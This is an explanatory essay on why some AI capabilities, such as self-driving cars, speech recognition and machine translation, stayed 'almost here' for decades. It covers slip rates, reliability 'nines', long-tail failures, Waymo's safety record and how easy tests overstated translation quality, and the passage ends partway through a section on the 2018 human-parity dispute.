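# Why some AI capabilities stay almost here for decades

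## What it means for a capability to be almost here

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are about as old as the field. Many of them concern a capability, meaning something an AI system can do at a stated level, with stated inputs and conditions, such as transcribing a clear telephone call or driving a passenger across a city in daylight. For some capabilities, the forecasts have followed a pattern. Somebody gives a convincing demonstration, and experts or company heads conclude that everyday use is a few years off. Those years pass without everyday use, and other people then make much the same forecast. A capability can stay almost here for decades in this way.

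The usual examples are machine translation, speech recognition and self-driving cars. After a public demonstration of machine translation in 1954, Léon Dostert of Georgetown University forecast that computers might be translating in important fields in "five, perhaps three, years" (Hutchins, 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*). For speech recognition, *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, by the researcher Roger Moore, lists Bill Gates's 2004 prediction that speech would be in every device within ten years and a Microsoft scientist's 2015 prediction that computers would understand people perfectly in under five. *‘Self-Driving’ Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype*, by the engineer Steven Shladover in Scientific American, reports that in the mid-2010s nearly every large car maker and technology company expected self-driving cars to be in widespread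 use by 2020.

People now use some version of all three, so anyone judging the old forecasts must first decide what would have counted as arrival.

### Four events that people call arrival

A demonstration usually comes first. It shows that a system can succeed at least once, on inputs its makers chose or accepted. In 2025, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about a perfect ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014. Karpathy came away thinking the technology was very close.

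A test score measures how often a system succeeds on inputs fixed in advance. If the system scores as well as people do, its makers may claim human parity, but that claim applies only to that particular test.

Deployment means routine use by people who bear the consequences when the system fails. It nearly always starts out restricted to certain places, hours, customers or subjects, often with staff on call. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has reached deployment, but only in cities it has chosen. Its service had reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Since 14 October, anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa has been able to download the app and hail a car (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*).

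A capability comes into general use when such restrictions stop mattering to ordinary people. Karpathy's test for driving was that people would no longer need a driver's licence, and by that test the end was "not near yet" in 2025.

An invented example shows what these differences do to a forecast. A researcher says in 2000 that computers will read doctors' handwriting by 2005, and events then run like this:

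| Event | What happens | Year | Against the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A laboratory shows a system reading 20 prescriptions that its staff picked | 2001 | 4 years early |
| High test score | A system matches pharmacists on a public collection of scanned prescriptions | 2004 | 1 year early |
| Restricted deployment | One hospital uses it on its own forms, and a pharmacist checks the doubtful ones | 2011 | 6 years late |
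| General use | Most pharmacies rely on it for whatever paper customers bring in | 2023 | 18 years late |

The researcher was right about the test and badly wrong about the pharmacies. Because the forecast mentioned neither one, an admirer and a critic can argue indefinitely about whether it was right without either getting a fact wrong.

One remedy is to date each event separately. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) reviews his 2018 forecasts, which did this for driverless taxis. He had given 2021 as the earliest date for a service with fixed pick-up points in one large US city, 2025 for a broader service in ten cities, 2028 for fifty cities, and 2032 for a service that, like an ordinary taxi, collects and drops people anywhere in its area. The outcomes were still hard to judge. By the start of 2025, Brooks granted that Waymo's San Francisco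 service looked and felt like the one dated 2032, but he withheld full credit because remote staff help the cars out of situations they cannot handle.

The terms also change meaning over time. Brooks writes that "self-driving car" once meant a family car that would take its owner anywhere and now means a taxi without a driver. Brooks keeps a list of twenty predictions made by executives around 2017. The deadlines for eighteen of them had passed by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none had come true, although driverless taxis were by then carrying paying passengers in five US cities.

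The four events don't have to come in the order of the table either. Every six years since 1997, researchers at a speech recognition workshop have estimated when each of a list of statements would come true. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) combines the first five of these surveys, which ask about use and accuracy separately. In 2021, the median answer was 2022 for voice recognition being commonly available at home and 2030 for it being as accurate as an average human transcriber. The researchers thus expected the technology to be common in homes years before it was that accurate, which makes sense if people mostly use it for tasks that need less accuracy, such as switching on a lamp.

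Brooks thinks predicted dates are often wrong because people confuse such events. He argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to become solid laboratory demonstrations, and that deployment follows a different time scale. People who confuse the two time scales can end up "outrageously wrong".

### Slip and slip rate

Measuring how late a capability is requires a milestone, an event specific enough to date. "A driverless taxi service opens to the public in one city" is specific enough, but "computers understand speech" is too vague. The slip is the number of years from the date a forecast gave for the milestone to the date it arrived or, if it hasn't arrived, to its new forecast date. In the invented case above, the slip for general use was 18 years.

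Slip has an obvious drawback: the final figure comes only after the event. The slip rate is available sooner, provided that somebody has asked a group of experts the same question twice. It uses the median forecast date, the one in the middle when all the answers stand in order:

slip rate = (new median date − old median date) ÷ (years between the surveys)

Take an invented survey in 2000 whose median date for some milestone is 2010, ten years away, and repeat it in 2006.

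- If the new median is still 2010, the slip rate is 0 ÷ 6 = 0. The wait has shrunk from ten years to four, as it should.
- A new median of 2016 gives 6 ÷ 6 = 1. Six years have gone by and the milestone is still ten years away.
- With a new median of 2019 the rate is 9 ÷ 6 = 1.5, and the wait has grown to thirteen years. The milestone is receding.

Slip rates between 0 and 1 are easy to underestimate. At a rate of 0.5, the expected date moves half a year later with each calendar year, so a ten-year wait becomes twenty if the rate holds. An expected wait of W years becomes W ÷ (1 − slip rate) years, which grows without limit as the rate approaches 1. A negative rate means that experts have moved the date earlier.

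The speech surveys contain examples of each. Moore and Marxer's respondents were asked in 1997 when voice control in cars would be as common as power windows, and they said 2007. In the four later surveys they said 2012, 2020, 2025 and 2030. The date slipped 23 years in 24 years, a rate of 0.96, and was always between nine and eleven years away. The median date for booking flights by voice over the telephone slipped faster, from 2010 in the 2003 survey to 2022 in the 2009 survey, a rate of 2. The date for a ten-minute telephone chat with a machine that the caller takes for a person stayed at 2050 in the first three surveys, a rate of 0, then moved earlier, to 2035 and then 2030. *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (Moore, 2005) reports that one respondent in 1997 answered every statement with "in 10 years" and joked that the answer had been valid for 25 years and would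 stay valid for 25 more, which is a slip rate of exactly 1.

These figures need some caution because they depend heavily on which average is used. Between 1997 and 2003 the overall median for the twelve original statements moved from 2010 to 2020, a rate of about 1.7. The most popular range of answers moved only five years, a rate of 0.8. The mean hardly moved, from 2056 to 2055, but it was distorted by a few answers such as 5001. The median is the best of the three, but it tends to jump by five or ten years because respondents like round numbers, and it gives no date if more than half of them answer "never". The group also changes from survey to survey, and had shrunk to 21 people by 2021. A rate over two decades is therefore more informative than one between neighbouring surveys. For all twelve statements together, the rate from 1997 to 2021 was 0.83.

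A slip rate also doesn't show what caused it. A rate of 1 could mean that nothing had improved, or equally that systems were improving quickly while researchers kept discovering how much was left to do.

### Success rates and nines

Some capabilities stay almost here partly because a system can look finished long before it is. Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 90% success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. When a demonstration works 90% of the time, Karpathy told Patel, "that's just the first nine." Each further nine requires cutting the failure rate tenfold.

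A system that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 99% of the time look much the same in a short demonstration. The first gets through five attempts without a failure 59% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself five times), and the second does so 95% of the time. An audience would probably see five clean runs from either system, so those runs are weak evidence of which one it is watching. At a thousand jobs a day, the first system fails about 100 times and the second about 10, and the people who deal with the failures would notice the difference within a day.

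Distinguishing a system that succeeds 90% of the time from a more reliable one takes more runs than a demonstration allows. It takes 29 clean runs in a row before the chance that a 90% system would produce them falls below one in twenty. Ruling out a 99% system by the same standard takes about 300 clean runs, and a 99.9% system about 3,000. Each additional nine of reliability takes about ten times as much testing to confirm.

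That arithmetic also holds only if the test inputs resemble the ones the system will meet in use, and in a demonstration they may not. The 1954 translation system handled more than 60 sentences, Hutchins reports, but it had a vocabulary of 250 items and six rules, and its makers had picked the sentences. However many of those sentences it translated, the results couldn't show how often it would succeed on Russian text in general. Karpathy similarly trusts a demonstration somewhat more if visitors can interact with it than if its makers prepared it for show, though he trusts neither kind very much.

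Raising a success rate from 90% to 99% adds nine percentage points, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one, so progress seems to stall on an ordinary chart even though each step cuts failures tenfold. Measured reliability also depends on the unit. A transcription system that gets 99% of words right will get a ten-word sentence entirely right only about 90% of the time, if its errors occur at random. It has two nines per word but one per sentence, so a forecaster who mistakes the per-word rate for the per-sentence rate will overestimate its reliability by one nine.

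### Five explanations

Why, then, did some milestones slip for decades? There are five main explanations.

- Rare errors take the longest to remove, because the situations behind them are so many and each comes up so seldom.
- The tests measured something easier than the real job, so high scores came well before usefulness.
- A method was missing, and more work on the existing ones would not have been enough.
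- Use has a threshold: until a system beats the existing way of working, even after the costs of checking, errors and reorganisation, people have little reason to adopt it, however fast it improves.
- The forecasting was faulty, and the technology took about as long as anyone should have expected.

All five explanations can be true together. Rare errors may have persisted because a method was missing, and a forecaster may have been too hopeful because a test was easy. Faulty forecasting explains why a predicted date was too early, whereas rare errors, missing methods and thresholds explain why the capability arrived late. Easy tests can contribute to either, by raising hopes or by steering research towards the wrong problem.

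Each of these causes probably played some part in any given case, so showing that one did is not very informative. It is more useful to estimate how much of the delay each explains, which could easily differ between cars and translation. The answer also affects what to expect next. If a missing method caused most of the delay, the delay can end abruptly once somebody finds one. If rare errors caused most of it, progress is more likely to be gradual.

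## The view that the rarest errors take longest to remove, and the case of self-driving cars

Andrej Karpathy calls the years that follow a good demonstration a "march of nines". He told Patel in October 2025 that each nine takes the same amount of work as the one before. Cutting failures from 10% to 1% therefore takes about as much work as cutting them from 1% to 0.1%, although hardly any passengers would notice the second improvement. The first failures have common causes, so one repair prevents many of them, but later failures arise in situations that are each rare, so a repair prevents only a few.

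Karpathy expects a long gap between demonstration and product only where failures have severe consequences, as when a car hits somebody. He would include serious software, but not programs that people write for fun.

### The arithmetic of equal work

If each nine takes T years, getting from one nine to k nines takes

(k − 1) × T years

Karpathy's experience at Tesla gives a rough value for T. His team got through "maybe three nines or two nines" in about five years, so T was roughly 1.7 to 2.5 years. With T = 2 and a target of five nines, the wait is (5 − 1) × 2 = 8 years. A car that completed 90% of its trips in 2014, around the time of Karpathy's perfect ride, would complete 99.999% of them in 2022.

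Someone watching the percentage would expect a much shorter wait. If a system goes from 0% to 90% in two years, the last ten points would take less than three months at the same pace.

As with transcription, the number of nines depends on the unit, and it also depends on what counts as a failure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed the data Waymo filed with California's regulator for the third quarter of 2026. Remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times, about 4 times per 100 rides or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. If needing help counts as a failure, the cars have 1.4 nines per ride and 2.3 per mile, though the per-ride figure is slightly too low because some of those cars were empty. The cars have far more nines if only crashes that injure somebody count. Waymo reports 0.67 of those per million miles across five metropolitan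 areas, which is just over six nines per mile and between five and six per ride.

Measuring reliability per mile instead of per trip doesn't change how long it takes to add a nine (a tenfold cut in the failure rate), but mixing the two units can make a forecast wrong by years. Suppose a car completes 90% of ten-mile trips, which is one nine per trip but about two per mile. Its makers want at most one failure in 100 million miles, or eight nines per mile. They need six more nines, which will take 12 years if each takes two. A forecaster who subtracts the one nine per trip from the eight per mile would predict 14 years.

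Karpathy's claim that each additional nine of reliability takes equal work is an impression from experience, and he said he was unsure how many nines the Tesla team had gained. Equal work also means equal time only if effort stays steady, and in driving it hasn't.

### Why repairs may not add up

Karpathy's version is fairly hopeful, because it implies that developers will keep adding nines of reliability. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that this is guaranteed. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he argued that developers who simply drive, wait for a failure and fix it may never reach acceptable safety, because the surprises on real roads may be too numerous and too varied.

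A hypothetical example shows how that could happen. A new driverless car fails once every 1,000 miles in each of two towns. In the first town, ten kinds of situation cause all the failures, and each kind comes up once in 10,000 miles. In the second, the failures come from 100,000 kinds of situation, each occurring once in 100 million miles. The manufacturer drives a million miles in each town and fixes every kind of failure it finds.

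In the first town, each kind of failure comes up about 100 times in that distance, so the manufacturer finds and fixes them all. In the second town, the car fails about 1,000 times, almost always in a new way. After 1,000 repairs, 99% of the kinds of failure remain, and the car still fails once every 1,010 miles.

Real roads are somewhere in between, and the driving needed depends on how quickly risk falls as situations get rarer. In a simple model, situations fall into classes, each ten times rarer than the last, and a team has fixed roughly everything common enough to have come up in the miles it has driven. If each class carries a tenth of the risk of the one before, the next nine takes ten times as much driving as the team has done so far. If each carries a third, the next nine takes roughly a hundred times as much. As that fraction approaches one, extra driving removes almost no risk,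 and the distribution has the heavy tail that worries Koopman.

Under the same model, nines of reliability could arrive at regular intervals for a while. In the milder case, a company whose total mileage grows tenfold every two years gains a nine every two years. If its mileage grows more slowly, each nine takes longer.

Koopman also worries that very rare events will start to show up when ten times as many cars are on the road, as Squair (2018) reports in *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*. Waymo gave four million rides in California in the third quarter of 2026, and at that volume a one-in-a-million event happens about four times a quarter. The worst events may still be missing from the training data. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares a severe crash to winning a lottery in reverse. A training set probably won't include such a crash, just as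 a sample of tickets probably won't include the grand prize.

The weak point in the two-towns picture is its assumption that each repair fixes only one kind of situation. A driver who has learned to avoid a fallen ladder will probably avoid a fallen mattress too. Koopman grants that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situation will help. How much it will help is an empirical question, and probably the main one dividing Koopman, who is pessimistic, from Karpathy, who expects steady progress.

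### From a van in Pittsburgh to the promises of 2016

Karpathy traces the first demonstrations to 1986, when researchers at Carnegie Mellon had a van that drove itself on roads. In 1995 two of the university's researchers, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a car that steered itself for 98.2% of the 2,849 miles. By distance that is nearly two nines (99%), but the driving was mostly on motorways and the researchers worked the pedals.

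From there, a nine every two years would have brought five nines in about 2001. That didn't happen, and Google didn't start its car project, the future Waymo, until 2009. Perhaps few people were working on the problem, in which case each nine could still have taken equal work. Or the cars may have lacked something that more test driving could not supply, such as reliable recognition of what their cameras saw. Patel suggested something similar to Karpathy, that much of the time had gone on basic perception and common sense, and Karpathy agreed only in part. Either way, the march of nines describes the years before about 2014 poorly.

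It fits the next decade better. By 2015 the demonstrations were good enough to persuade people who knew the technology well, and promises followed:

| Who | When | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's car project | March 2015 | Urmson's 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence at 16, about four and a half years later | 16-year-olds still needed one |
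| Baidu, the Chinese search company | June 2016 | Mass production of driverless cars within five years | Baidu began charging for rides with nobody at the wheel in parts of two Chinese cities in August 2022 |
| Ford | August 2016 | A car without steering wheel or pedals, in a ride service by 2021 | Ford never launched one |
| John Zimmer, president of Lyft | September 2016 | Self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years, and private car ownership would all but end in big US cities by 2025 | Neither happened |
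| Elon Musk, head of Tesla | October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla made no such trip by then |

Some of these people had investors to impress, but Urmson had run the leading project for years and was in a good position to know. The promises are what one would expect from people who had seen systems reach 90 or 99 percent reliability and thought the remaining errors would be easy to remove.

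Then companies began to give up. In October 2022, Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the developer they jointly backed. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and concluded that profitable self-driving at scale was a long way off.

A year later in San Francisco, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, General Motors' subsidiary. The taxi braked but still hit her. It then tried to pull over, as a car should after most collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

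The Cruise crash fits Koopman's description almost exactly, because a sensible rule met a combination of events that its makers had apparently not planned for. It is a weaker example of a company failing because of a rare event, since the regulator also accused Cruise of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. A more open company might have kept its permits or won them back sooner.

### What has arrived

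Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. It gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, and passed 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024. eWeek counted 250,000 rides a week in April 2025, and Waymo reached 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026.

Waymo forecast a million rides a week by the end of 2026. In mid-November it still put the figure at more than half a million (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). It would have to nearly double its rides in about six weeks, so it will almost certainly miss the forecast. eWeek had projected from earlier growth that Waymo would reach a million by early 2026, which it did not. Rides rose fivefold in the eleven months to April 2025 and doubled in the next eleven, but they have risen little since.

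Construction zones explain some of the slowdown. Waymo began carrying the public on freeways in November 2025, after years of testing there. It stopped in May 2026 because its cars had driven into freeway construction zones, and it issued a software recall covering 3,871 vehicles (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Hubbard calculates that Waymo's rides in California fell from about 315,000 a week in June to an average of 288,000 a week in July and August, which coincided with the pause.

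Waymo began gradually resuming freeway rides in late July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard", and Waymo paused freeway rides in every city it serves.

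That is good evidence for Koopman's side. The company had repaired this kind of failure and put the cars back on the freeway, but it happened again within about three months. Construction zones are common, but any particular arrangement of cones, signs, lorries and police cars is rare, so a repair based on last spring's arrangements may not cover this autumn's. Still, one failed repair doesn't show that repairs generally fail, and the cars have done very well on surface streets.

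Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

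These are Waymo's own figures, so an outside check matters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, made one using crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, which the institute compared with some 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places and period. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the gap ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, though in Austin the cars did slightly worse than people, on a small sample. For crashes with injuries, the institute found that Waymo's rate was 81% lower, almost exactly the company's own figure.

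In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president said the cars are safer "on a limited scale". Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways, where California considers the cars dangerous, so the company's excellent record doesn't contradict the state's ban.

Most of the remaining injuries come from ordinary crashes. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance would have had 404 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, while its cars had 15. The reduction in front-to-rear injury crashes was only about half, from an estimated 169 for human drivers to 88 for Waymo's cars, and these now make up nearly half of all the injury crashes its cars are in. The count includes crashes that were entirely someone else's fault, and a car has a limited ability to avoid being hit from behind. In everyday traffic, other road users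 may therefore limit the next nine of reliability more than strange situations do. The reliability tail matters most for events too rare to show in these averages, such as a car driving among road workers at freeway speed.

Tesla relies mainly on cameras and builds software meant to work on nearly any road, while Waymo uses more sensors and opens one area at a time. Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on this and isn't a neutral judge, thinks Tesla's approach will scale better. Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began giving some rides there without one. By then, people could use Tesla's software in their own cars almost anywhere, as many had imagined in 2016, but it wasn't reliable enough for them to stop watching the road and being ready to take over. Waymo had reached higher reliability, but only in the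 areas it had opened.

### How many miles count as proof

Even if an engineer had built a self-driving car in 2016 that was as safe as a human driver, showing that it was that safe would still have taken a long time.

If a car has a probability p of failing on each trial, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the worst failure rate that a clean record still allows, at 95% confidence, set that equal to 0.05:

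(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. Dividing 3 by an error rate of 1% gives the 300 or so clean runs needed to rule out a 99% system.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this to driving in *Driving to Safety* (2016). US traffic accidents then killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car was no worse, its makers would have to drive it n miles without a death, where 3/n equals that rate. This is about 275 million miles, which would take a test fleet of 100 cars twelve and a half years, running day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. If there were one death, the bound would rise from 3/n to 4.74/n, and the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

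The argument was not new. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complains that the RAND researchers overlooked two aerospace versions of it from almost 25 years earlier, one by Butler and Finelli and the other by Littlewood and Strigini.

Waymo's total of 271 million miles is now almost exactly RAND's number, and it provides strong evidence that the cars cause less serious harm than human drivers, but weaker evidence about deaths alone. The company's published rate counts deaths together with serious injuries, and by that measure its cars had about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Three crashes in 271 million miles put the 95% upper bound at about 0.03 per million miles, roughly a seventh of the human rate. At the national death rate RAND used, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths in that distance,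 so even a perfect record would barely establish that the cars do no worse.

In the same thread, Koopman (2025) lists reasons why past miles may count for less than their number suggests. Every software update, perhaps weekly, could invalidate earlier experience, as could changes in the surroundings. The human rate to beat also varies a great deal and is hard to determine. The software updates are a problem for anyone who believes in the march of nines, because if engineers keep repairing the car, the car that drove the first 100 million miles differs from the one on the road today. The average over all 271 million miles would understate today's safety if the repairs worked, and could hide a new fault if one of them didn't.

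Another engineer, whom Les quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that RAND asked whether test driving could justify allowing self-driving cars on the road at all. Judging cars that have already been on the road for years is easier. Aviation regulators can see from the statistics that most large airliners have been safe, but when they review a new type for approval, they have to decide whether it will be one of the few that aren't.

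The difficulty of proving safety probably caused little of the delay. Waymo opened to the public in 2020 after driving a small fraction of the miles in RAND's estimate. It says it judges readiness by a broader safety case and uses crash statistics as a check afterwards. If regulators had insisted on RAND's standard, proving the technology safe could easily have taken longer than developing it.

### Whether driving arrived or the milestone moved

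Waymo reached deployment partly by restricting its cars to urban roads that it has mapped in advance, a limitation that Quartz (2026) mentions in its account of the safety figures. Remote staff also help when a car gets stuck. Karpathy told Patel that companies of this kind "haven't actually removed the person" but moved them out of sight, though he said he had no inside knowledge of Waymo.

Waymo's decision to limit its service to a well-mapped part of Phoenix supports the view in one way, because limiting the area helps only if many failures would happen outside it. If failures had come evenly from ordinary driving, Waymo would have had just as many of them there, and the restriction would have been pointless. The company worked around the rare errors by avoiding the situations that caused them where it could and handing some of the remaining situations to people.

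It also shows that a rule about nines can't predict when people will start using something. The eight years in the worked example are the time needed to reach five nines on a fixed set of roads under a fixed definition of failure. But a company can pick easier roads, or build a car that stops and asks for help, which turns a dangerous failure into a short delay. If each call for help counts as a failure, the Californian cars had only 1.4 nines per ride, yet customers were taking about 357,000 rides a week in September. The cars that drove into the closure in November are more worrying than the thousands that stop every week, because they apparently didn't detect that anything was wrong.

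Brooks's point that "self-driving car" has changed its meaning settles most of the argument over how late the technology was, because people who say it was a little late and people who say it was very late are often talking about different promises. Two promises from the same period of optimism show the difference. Ford gave 2021 as the date for a driverless ride service. If Waymo's 50,000 weekly rides in 2024 count as that service arriving, it was about three years late, which is respectable for a hard technology. Urmson's promise was about not needing a licence. It fell due around the end of 2019 and is already seven years late and still unmet.

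The two milestones would merge if the fences kept expanding until nobody noticed them. Driverless taxis carried paying passengers in five US cities at the end of 2025, and Waymo alone was in 15 by the end of October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). If every city had its own long tail of rare errors, expanding to each one would have taken years, so most of what the cars learn in one city must carry over to the next. This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Koopman. But expansion requires money as well as reliability. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Karpathy thinks making such a service economical will still take long, hard work.

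Koopman told Congress in July 2023 that the technology would easily need five years to mature, "or perhaps 25 years" (Koopman (2023), in *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*). That means it would mature between 2028 and 2048. Ten new cities in ten months make the earlier dates look possible, at least for taxis on city streets. The later dates are still easy to believe for a privately owned car that can drive on any freeway, including through roadworks.

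## The view that tests measured something easier, and the case of machine translation

A car that drives well for an hour has done an hour of the real job, and its rarer failures would show up in a long enough drive. Some other tests leave out the hard part of the job, however long they run. For example, a test made up of short news sentences can't show whether a system would translate contracts or film subtitles well.

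An evaluation mismatch is a difference between what a test measures and what practical use requires. On this view, a capability looks close because its tests leave out whatever makes practical use hard. Researchers do well on the easy part, and forecasters then treat the score as the share of the job that is done.

### How a test can be easier than the job

A test of translation can be easier than a translator's work in several ways:

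- It can use easier texts, such as news in standard spelling instead of forum posts or the transcript of a noisy video.
- It can hide context. Judges who see one sentence at a time won't notice that a translation gives the same company two different names.
- Its metric can measure something other than quality, such as how many words a translation shares with one that a person wrote.
- It can compare the machine with a weak human baseline, such as a hurried translator who doesn't know the subject.
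- It can count a severe error as little worse than a trivial one.

The severity of errors is easy to overlook because an average score hides it. Suppose two systems each translate 1,000 sentences from medicine leaflets, and judges score every sentence out of 100. System A gets 990 sentences exactly right but reverses the meaning of the other ten, for example by dropping the "not" from "do not take with alcohol", and those ten score 0. System B always gets the meaning right, but its style is slightly clumsy throughout, so every sentence scores 95.

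A averages 99 and B averages 95. But if a leaflet has 40 sentences and the errors fall at random, about 33% of A's leaflets (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) contain at least one reversed instruction. None of B's do, so a pharmacist would choose B.

A has the higher average because the scoring treats a reversed instruction, which loses 100 points, as 20 times as bad as a clumsy sentence, which loses 5. A has ten reversed instructions and B has 1,000 clumsy sentences, so B is the better choice if a reversed instruction is really more than 100 times as bad. Any average assumes a ratio like this, even if nobody chose it deliberately. An automatic metric that compares words could be even more misleading, since a missing "not" leaves most of the sentence intact. If it gave the ten reversed instructions 90 each, A would average 99.9.

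Real systems can combine high scores with frequent errors too. *Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the previous translation model from Tencent, a Chinese internet company, scored between 88 and 92 out of 100 across 33 languages on FLORES-200, a standard test. But on 5,000 samples of real-world text, 56% of the model's translations had at least one accuracy problem, and 21% omitted or added something. Many of those problems may have been minor, but an error that looks minor can be serious in use. In a video game, for example, one broken formatting tag can stop the program working.

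### From the 1954 demonstration to the ALPAC report

The Georgetown–IBM demonstration of January 1954 used a handful of rules to translate unusually easy, hand-picked sentences. With his forecast of three to five years, Dostert in effect assumed that the rest of Russian would need only more words and more rules of the same sort.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had been the first person to work full time on machine translation, explained in 1960 why that would not be enough. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* contains a famous example about a boy who is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." The argument goes roughly like this:

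1. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or a small enclosure for children, and a translator into most languages has to pick one.
2. The grammar of the sentence fits both meanings.
3. A human reader picks the enclosure at once, from knowing how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens usually are.
4. A machine would need that knowledge too. Since other sentences depend on other facts, it would need something like a universal encyclopaedia.

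Bar-Hillel thought the idea of giving a machine such an encyclopaedia was absurd, and concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible at all. He thought early progress had misled researchers because the many problems they had solved were the simplest ones.

Bar-Hillel correctly identified what the demonstrations had left out, but he was wrong that no machine would ever manage it. Language models have since acquired much of this knowledge from text, and they translate the sentence about the pen easily.

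In 1966 ALPAC, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, concluded in *Language and Machines* that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It found recent machine translations of scientific Russian less readable than the output from 1954. This was because the newer systems were translating ordinary scientific prose, while the 1954 system had translated only sentences that suited it. ALPAC called the early results "deceptively encouraging", and most US funding for the field ended.

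The comparison is probably the best historical evidence for the view that tests measured something easier. Easy tests explain well why Dostert's forecast was too early, but they don't explain why good translation took another fifty years, because after 1966 hardly any research funders still believed the demonstrations.

Some narrow uses did arrive in the meantime. By the mid-1960s, the US Air Force was translating Russian scientific texts by machine, with people correcting the output. From the late 1970s, Canada's weather service used a system called Météo to translate forecasts from English into French. Weather forecasts have a small vocabulary and few constructions, so in this one case the job did resemble the test. What Dostert promised came about five years late if the Air Force's machine counts, and more than half a century late if he meant decent translation of whatever text people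 bring.

From about 1990, researchers increasingly built systems that learned from large collections of existing translations. In *BLEU* (2002), Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced a quick way to score the results. Their metric counts how many short runs of words in a machine's translation also occur in a human one. A team could now test an idea overnight, which must have sped up research a good deal. But BLEU gives a low score to a good translation that uses different words, and takes off little for a missing "not". Google began moving its translation service to neural networks in 2016, and the results improved so much that researchers started comparing them with professional translations.

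### The 2018 dispute over human parity

In March 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system had reached human parity. They meant that judges' scores for the machine and for human translators had no statistically significant difference.

Microsoft tested its systems on 2,001 sentences from news articles. Bilingual crowd workers saw one sentence at a time and scored, from 0 to 100, how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning of the Chinese. Microsoft's best system and a new professional translation both averaged about 69. The company limited its claim to this language pair and kind of text. It also published its data, so other researchers could repeat the comparison under different conditions.

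For *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk had professional translators compare Microsoft's output with the human version, either as isolated sentences or as whole articles. Some judged adequacy (how well the translation conveyed the original), and others judged fluency (how good the English was).

| What the judges compared | Preferred the machine | No preference | Preferred the human |
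|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The machine's nine-point lead on the adequacy of single sentences could easily be chance, which agrees with Microsoft's result. The human version led by 15 points on the adequacy of whole articles, which is unlikely to be chance. In one article, the machine gave the same WeChat service three different English names, each of which looked fine by itself. The professionals preferred the human version for fluency, even in single sentences. Microsoft's test could hardly have detected that preference, since it measured only meaning.

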